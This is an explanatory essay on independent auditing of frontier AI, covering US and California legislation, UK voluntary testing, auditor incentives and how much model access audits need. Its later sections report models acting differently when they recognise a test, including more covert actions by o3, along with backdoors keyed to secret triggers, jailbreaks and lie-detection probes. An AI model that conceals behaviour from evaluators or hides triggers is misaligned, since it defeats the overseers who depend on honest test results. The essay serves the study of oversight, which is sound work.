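The original bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

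Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. On 4 December there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes audits, was nevertheless more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

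Another bill would give the government itself the right to examine models. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

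The company would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA would itself need enough skilled staff to finish its reviews before the deadline.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would deal mostly with a private verifier it had hired, while officials would read the reports and intervene if something looked very bad. Gottheimer's bill would instead make government approval a normal part of releasing a powerful model, which the June executive order disclaims.

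### Britain's voluntary testing

AISI, the testing institute in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on developers' cooperation to examine models before release. It can ask a company for a model but can't order the company to provide one. Levi and colleagues described its access in June 2026 as "currently voluntary", though they thought the British government had a more established role in testing than the American one.

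Voluntary access has sometimes worked better than the threat of law. AISI tested Mythos, for instance, while the European Commission was still waiting for access. Companies may share more readily with a body that can't fine them. But a company may be least willing to share the model that worries it most, and AISI could not require it to.

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek a law covering developers of the most powerful models. Nearly two years later, testing was still voluntary. How much a law would change depends on what it would let AISI demand. If it only required developers to provide the finished product a week before launch, testers would get less than a cooperative company might offer voluntarily.

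Other British authorities do have compulsory powers. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the data protection regulator to demand information from a company and inspect how it handles personal data. According to Levi and colleagues, data protection authorities in Britain and the EU may also expect a developer to consult them before releasing a model that poses a high remaining risk to individuals. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to demand information from search services and from sites where users share content, which include some chatbots.

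Governments could use these powers to expose a company that trained a model on people's medical records or ignored illegal content on its service. The powers are poorly suited to the hospital problem, because a model can explain how to break into a network without misusing anyone's personal data or showing one user's posts to another.

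## Who decides which auditors are qualified and independent?

So far, AI companies have mostly decided which auditors are qualified and independent. METR and Apollo Research work inside companies by invitation, and an AI auditor in the United States doesn't need a licence. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of a White House statement, reports that on 3 December 2026 the six companies that had signed the White House Accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will have to choose one before California, the first state to regulate AI auditors, has said what it expects of auditors.

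### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. These are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would probably count. A set of hacking tests might not, in which case the hired evaluator in the hospital example could run them without registering.

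Registering as an auditor looks easy. According to the text on CalMatters, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, a list of the California laws it audits against and its standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require the agency to check whether the auditor is competent, and the register must include a statement that a listing isn't an endorsement. Audit teams must have the skills for the job, but the agency would normally learn of an incompetent team only if someone complained.

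The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, though a reasonable fee from the client doesn't count as one. They may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had real responsibility for its subject while working for the client. Nobody on the team may seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

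An early draft would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text dropped this restriction, so an auditor could deliver a lenient report and apply for a job with the client immediately afterwards.

Under AB 1405, auditors must give the client a report that describes the audit's scope and results, whether the company followed its own safety rules, and any important gaps in the auditors' evidence or access. They must also suggest fixes where appropriate. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, whereas the Illinois act requires the company to publish a redacted copy of its audit report. California's auditors must keep their reports and evidence for ten years, which could help an investigator later.

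Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

Licensed accounting firms are treated differently from other auditors. A firm satisfies the independence and reporting rules if it follows its own profession's standards, so the accounting profession will largely decide what independence means for these firms. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

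### Credentials for verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. An auditor that earns it becomes an independent verification organisation, or IVO. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show that it is competent and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency will consider the applicant's staff, its conflicts of interest and whether it depends on the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

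The agency can suspend or withdraw an IVO's credential for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

AI companies will have some say in who qualifies. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Good criteria would be hard to write without these engineers, who know how the systems work, but their employers have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

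Neither law requires a company to be audited, and SB 813 says so expressly. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, an earlier audit to a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Lawyers writing on Mondaq find the exact meaning unclear but think courts may count the audit in the company's favour. It could also count against the company. If the auditor had found the hospital problem and the company had released the model anyway, the hospital's lawyers would want to show the jury the report.

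An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies a defence against claims for injury or property damage if the model was certified at the time. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two laws, according to *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. The companies could easily endorse them because nearly all the duties fall on auditors.

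### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs is older than SB 813. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

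For example, the government might set a limit on how much a model may help a novice attack a hospital. Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest reliable way to check models against that limit. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' models kept exceeding the limit.

Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, proposed a voluntary version in which companies that joined would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that licensed verifiers could separate the factual question of how dangerous a model is from the political question of how much danger to accept. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, names Fathom as the bill's source. The final law keeps the private verifiers but sets no minimum safety level for models.

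### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

The policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that private verifiers would compete to please their clients. Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to grade each bundle, hoping for AAA, the safest grade. If an agency's staff thought a bundle didn't deserve it, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor.

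The government had certified these agencies too. But an agency that refused to give easy grades would lose business immediately, while one that gave them could expect any punishment to come years later and to be small enough to survive.

Scholl thinks the incentives in AI could be worse. Someone buying a building usually wants strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client would have trouble replacing it.

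Supporters of licensed verifiers can reply that a state can revoke a bad verifier's licence, which would threaten its whole business. Auditors can also lose business when their reputation suffers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it audited. Congress then set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies still pay their auditors, so auditors can be paid by their clients and still be seriously supervised.

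Scholl doubts that governments would impose the harshest penalties. They have avoided destroying other big accounting firms because so few are left, and a country with only three or four competent AI verifiers would have the same problem. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Scholl also doesn't believe that verifiers can keep facts out of politics, and points out that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of political fights. I think this objection is weaker than the one about incentives, because a measurement can be useful even if politicians argue about it.

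### Two auditors and one client

Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Suppose the company in the hospital example needs an audit before release and can choose between two licensed firms. The strict firm has an 80% chance of finding the fault. The lenient firm runs fewer tests and has a 20% chance. Both charge $1 million, but the audit costs the strict firm $600,000 and the lenient firm $300,000.

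If the auditor finds the fault, the company loses $10 million by delaying the release to fix it. If the auditor misses it, attackers do $100 million of damage, and the company expects to pay $5 million of that in compensation.

With the strict firm, the company expects to lose $10 million: the $1 million fee, $8 million from delay (80% of $10 million) and $1 million in compensation (20% of $5 million). With the lenient firm, it expects to lose $7 million, so it hires the lenient firm and would do so even if the strict firm charged nothing.

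| Arrangement | Company's expected cost, strict firm | Company's expected cost, lenient firm | Who gets the job | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | $10 million | $7 million | Lenient firm | 20% |
| Company chooses, shared fund pays | $9 million | $6 million | Lenient firm | 20% |
| Random assignment | No choice | No choice | Either, with equal chances | 50% |
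| Independent body chooses the more accurate firm | No choice | No choice | Strict firm | 80% |
| Company chooses, auditor owes $10 million for a missed fault | $11.6 million | $14.3 million | Strict firm | 80% |

A shared fund for audit fees helps only if whoever runs it also chooses the auditor. If the company still chooses, it will still prefer a lenient firm, because the fee was never its main reason for doing so.

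Random assignment stops the lenient firm from winning business by being lenient, but it doesn't reward the strict firm for auditing well. The lenient firm makes $700,000 on each audit and the strict firm $400,000, so the strict firm has a reason to cut its tests. Scholl similarly argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. The US Senate voted in 2010 to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain issuers, but the final law ordered a study instead.

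Making auditors liable works only if the penalty is large. If the penalty matched the FTX accountants' fine, the lenient firm would expect to pay about $600,000 per audit and still profit at its old fee. With a $10 million penalty, it would have to charge at least $8.3 million to break even, while the strict firm could charge $2.6 million. But a small non-profit couldn't pay $10 million, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most such lawsuits.

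The company's choice also depends on its own liability. If it expected to pay more than $10 million of the damage itself, it would choose the strict firm even without any of these reforms. The early drafts of SB 813 would have encouraged it to choose the lenient firm instead. If a certificate protected the company from paying any compensation, the lenient firm would cost it $3 million and the strict firm $9 million. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

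An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants that by law had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

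These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the result can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement that a model is safe. But paying for accuracy partly answers Scholl, because it gives randomly assigned auditors a reason to do good work. A state could try something similar in AI by planting known faults in test models and seeing which auditors find them.

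### Who pays the evaluators?

In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. The letter's minimum conditions, as reported by the news agency AFP, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator does not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

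Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes what appears to be the same letter, which had more than 200 signatories by then. The signatories also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They said companies should admit several groups and give them all the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

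On the day AFP reported the letter, Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, whose Faculty business will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

The arrangement seems to conflict with the letter's condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint group to help companies adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An Accenture evaluator who published a damning report could make Claude harder for colleagues to sell. But with annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business far more easily than a small evaluator could. Anthropic says the funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

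METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own money for its work at Anthropic. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks is hardly neutral, since he has publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. His criticism points to a gap in the letter's minimum conditions, which cover ownership, business and payment but not friendships, former colleagues or donors who have also invested in the company. It doesn't show that METR has softened a finding.

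METR also still needs the companies' goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to give them access again, and she wonders what they avoid saying.

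Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool funding for evaluators. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. Accreditation would give the body some say over who is qualified, but if companies could still choose among accredited evaluators, they might pick the most lenient.

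### Too few evaluators

Stricter independence rules also reduce the number of eligible auditors, because many people who can do the work come from AI companies. California's 12-month rule is a compromise that lets a former OpenAI safety researcher audit OpenAI after a waiting period.

According to guidelines that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology helped write, a good audit may also need expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and auditors should examine the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. Few organisations can do all of that, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of them control oversight.

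New laws could soon increase demand for auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of models every four months. Anthropic supports that bill, while OpenAI supports a narrower version. If there aren't enough experts, companies may hire whoever is available and can deliver an acceptable report on time. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show.

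### What California's experts recommend

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order doesn't change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors can work without registering until 2029.

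The order also asked for recommendations on whether the largest developers should have to admit IVOs to their premises and have their safety frameworks independently verified. Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise the agency: former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, Stanford professor Rob Reich, and Hadfield, who had helped develop the idea of regulatory markets.

Their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go much further than the September laws. The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and release their models. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that wasn't independent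 or competent enough. Officials could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. In the example of the two firms, the company could then no longer pick the lenient one, though the result would depend on how the state chose. The experts also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing rather than the auditors themselves.

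Freedman welcomed the report as a "detailed roadmap", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Nothing in the report is binding without legislation. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted bills and wanted lawmakers to pass them before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January if the work is unfinished.

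### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried making audits compulsory, with poor results. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates they use the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

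The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, for instance, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside interviews and CVs can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone that it made this decision or why.

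In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Employers had a reason to decide that, since a published audit showing bias could help an applicant sue them.

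The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases.

Laws on frontier AI make it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Illinois decides who needs an audit partly by annual revenue, which is much easier to check than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. California's AB 1405 may have a problem closer to New York's, because evaluators could try to avoid its independence rules by arguing that their work isn't a covered audit. The agency also depends on reports of misconduct to find violations, and few outsiders will be able to report misconduct if the audit reports stay private.

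## How much access does an audit need?

A competent, independent auditor can still miss a fault if the company gives it too little access. The access it needs depends on the question. Anyone who can use a chatbot can check whether it will explain how to break into a hospital's network. If the model refuses, an auditor usually has to examine or retrain it to find out whether it could still give the explanation. The auditor has to read managers' records to find out whether they knew the model could do this.

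Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access, and more when the audit calls for it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. The two papers agree that some audits need more than a model's outputs.

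### What outputs can show

Cen and Alur compare testing a finished model with examining its training data, training procedure or design, each of which can reveal a problem. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's formula for ranking news feed posts gave reactions such as the angry emoji five times the weight of a "like". The company discovered only in 2019 that this promoted misinformation and toxic content. An auditor who had read the formula might have questioned the weighting sooner.

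Developers can produce very different models from the same data or the same design, so an auditor who sees only the data or design can't tell how the model behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. The auditor can run the tests before release, try situations that haven't happened yet and reuse the same tests on other companies' models, without seeing the company's secrets.

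Cen and Alur also thought that AI systems would be harder to coach than people. A hiring manager who knows about an audit can behave better than usual, but black-box results, they wrote, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. Newer models have made that claim hard to defend.

Auditors also can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur note that intent is often a factor in assigning blame under American law.

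### What internals and documents add

Casper and colleagues argue that people can type so many different things into a chatbot that testers have to guess which ones matter. A company that knows the testers' questions can correct its chatbot's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor with white-box access can search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, because it can calculate which small changes to an input push the model most towards failure. A black-box tester has to find those changes by trial and error. However, black-box testers can sometimes calculate attacks on a downloadable model and then try them on a closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

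White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. In the hospital example, an auditor could do the same to learn whether the model lacks the knowledge or declines to share it.

Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With only the chatbot's outputs, the auditor can compare the answers given to self-described liberals and conservatives, but can't test every topic. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a program to predict a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program does no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't pander to them. However, a better program might find a signal that this one missed.

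Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results help auditors avoid repeating work, and a developer's code can save them weeks of preparation. Auditors can also learn from documents why the company made a decision.

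While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat plausible for performance, since training code reveals little about what the model learned. But such tests don't help an auditor who wants to know whether the company skipped a safety check.

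After an incident, the most useful evidence may be a log. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business using another company's model can have the instructions it gave the model and a record of each action an agent took, even without access to the weights. A regulator called in afterwards usually starts without those instructions or records.

The outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in could read records of what the agents had done, but couldn't query the main model involved to see whether it would do the same again, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Most evaluators can query a model but lack such records. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI also limited them to seven questions.

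### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 requests at random from the kinds that people send to a chatbot, and the chatbot handles all of them safely. If it failed 0.1% of the time, it would pass all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Medical researchers use the same shortcut, called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, again at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a harm doesn't prove that the treatment never causes it.

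If people use a chatbot ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. An auditor who has run 3,000 tests without a failure can't tell whether the true number is 10,000 or zero. That many failures might be tolerable if they were rude answers, but not if they were usable plans for attacking hospitals. To rule out more than one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

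Cen and Alur show that an audit like this is a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. In the 3,000 tests, the auditor presumed that the chatbot failed too often, and the company needed good results to overturn that presumption. An auditor could also presume that the company complies and look for strong evidence that it doesn't. Which side benefits when there is little evidence depends on the presumption the auditor starts with.

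New York City's hiring law is Cen and Alur's main example. Suppose the law allowed a gap of at most 10 percentage points between selection rates, and an employer's tool selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, as in the earlier example. The employer gives the auditor records of ten applicants from each group, and the tool selected four of the white applicants and two of the Black applicants. The gap in this sample is 20 points, but the margin of error is about 39 points either way, so an auditor who presumes compliance has to pass the tool.

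With 1,000 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the margin of error falls to about 4 points and the tool fails. The employer is therefore better off handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance instead, 20 records aren't enough to pass, and an employer with a fair tool has reason to hand over more.

The city's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify what the auditor should presume. A hypothesis test can produce significant evidence against a presumption but never for it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is, more data won't produce a significant result except by chance. An auditor who checks 20 separate rules at 95% confidence can expect about one such false alarm even if the company obeys them all.

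### When the sum misleads

The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region.

Suppose it snows in one test in 100,000 but on one real trip in ten, and the car always fails in snow. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of never seeing snow. If it sees none, it would report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 10%. It would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing snow even once. Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately any statistical method can estimate the real failure rate from the original tests. With these figures, no method can guarantee an average error below about 2.4 percentage points.

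An auditor who knew a car would be driven in snow could test it in snow without looking at its software. In Srivastava's calculation, white-box auditors can also use samples from real conditions, so part of their advantage comes from better data. Deliberate tampering is harder to detect through testing. If someone builds a system that misbehaves only when it receives a secret digital key, testers without the key have practically no chance of discovering this from its outputs, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

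Ordinary use can also reveal problems that testers did not expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Other researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

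Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't reveal every case in which it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test 6.5% of the time, but the model's written reasoning mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. Running more of the same tests won't fix this, because it would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to read a model's internal activity and, where a company has the tools, suppress its recognition of tests. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the o3 experiment shows that black-box results can make a model look better than it is.

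### Seven levels of access and assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3) for outsiders who test what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can give.

| Level | What the auditor sees | For how long | What it supports |
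|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and raw chain of thought, including from versions without safety training or filters; basic information about training data, safeguards and internal tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance and the discovery of obvious faults; suits minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, its filters' responses and details of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | More reliable findings about the model's abilities and safeguards; suits a big jump in ability |
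| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal workings, complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate risk assessment; suits a model whose release depends on the result |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Outputs from several versions of one system, some non-public information and interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in this system |
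| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some internal workings, samples of logs, safety records and staff from several departments | Months | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3 (high) | Full internal workings of every model, training data, relevant internal communications and all relevant staff | Several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
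| AAL-4 (very high) | AAL-3 plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

Researchers define levels of audit access differently. Brundage and colleagues include the scores a model uses to choose words in their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues count them as "grey-box" access, meaning partial access to the model's internals. If an audit report describes the access only as "black-box", readers can't tell whether the auditors saw these scores.

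Evaluators have often received less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, less than the 20-day minimum, which they base on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As of January 2026, they believed that no outsider had tried white-box evaluation on a closed model.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. An AAL-2 auditor checks more for itself, including whether the model it tested is the one the company released. But it still sees only a sample of the company's work, and that work may also include customised versions for particular clients and experimental models for staff.

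Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the two higher levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but Anthropic withholds the model's architecture.

### When data can replace deeper access

Both sets of levels rest largely on expert judgement about what auditors need. In a paper of 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, tried to measure those needs. They varied an auditor's access to a model, its data and its computing power, then recorded how well the auditor did with each combination.

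Their simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that they train to do one auditing job. They choose a task with a known correct answer, such as judging whether a reply is a lie, and decide how to score the probe. Then they train it with every combination of resources and keep the best result for each. Finally, they draw curves through the combinations that do equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one curve includes both deep access with little data and shallow access with a lot of data, the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

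In the experiments, data means the number of queries to the model or, for the language models, the number of recorded conversations. Access ranges from the model's final answer, to the numerical score behind it, to the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the model's calculation. Computing power means the size of the probe, so the experiments are of little help in estimating how much computing power it would take to run thousands of hacking tests on a large model.

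The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries at a time. A bigger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

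The second task was to catch a cheating developer. On 1,500 small models, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on how well it separated honest from manipulated responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 no matter how much data or computing power it had.

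The results here depended heavily on access. The numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but faking all the calculations behind an answer would be much harder.

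In the third task, the probe had to detect lies in conversations where four real language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, had either answered honestly or lied on instruction. Using the same kind of score, Goyal and colleagues found that the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less.

| What the lie detector had | Average score |
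|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the lack of access to the hidden layers, except for Mistral's model. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On new kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average score of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, they did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training data often made results on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies.

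This is a problem for Apollo's proposal as well. An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know what kind of lie to expect and has no labelled examples of it. Access to the model's internals improves the auditor's chances but doesn't make lie detection reliable. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

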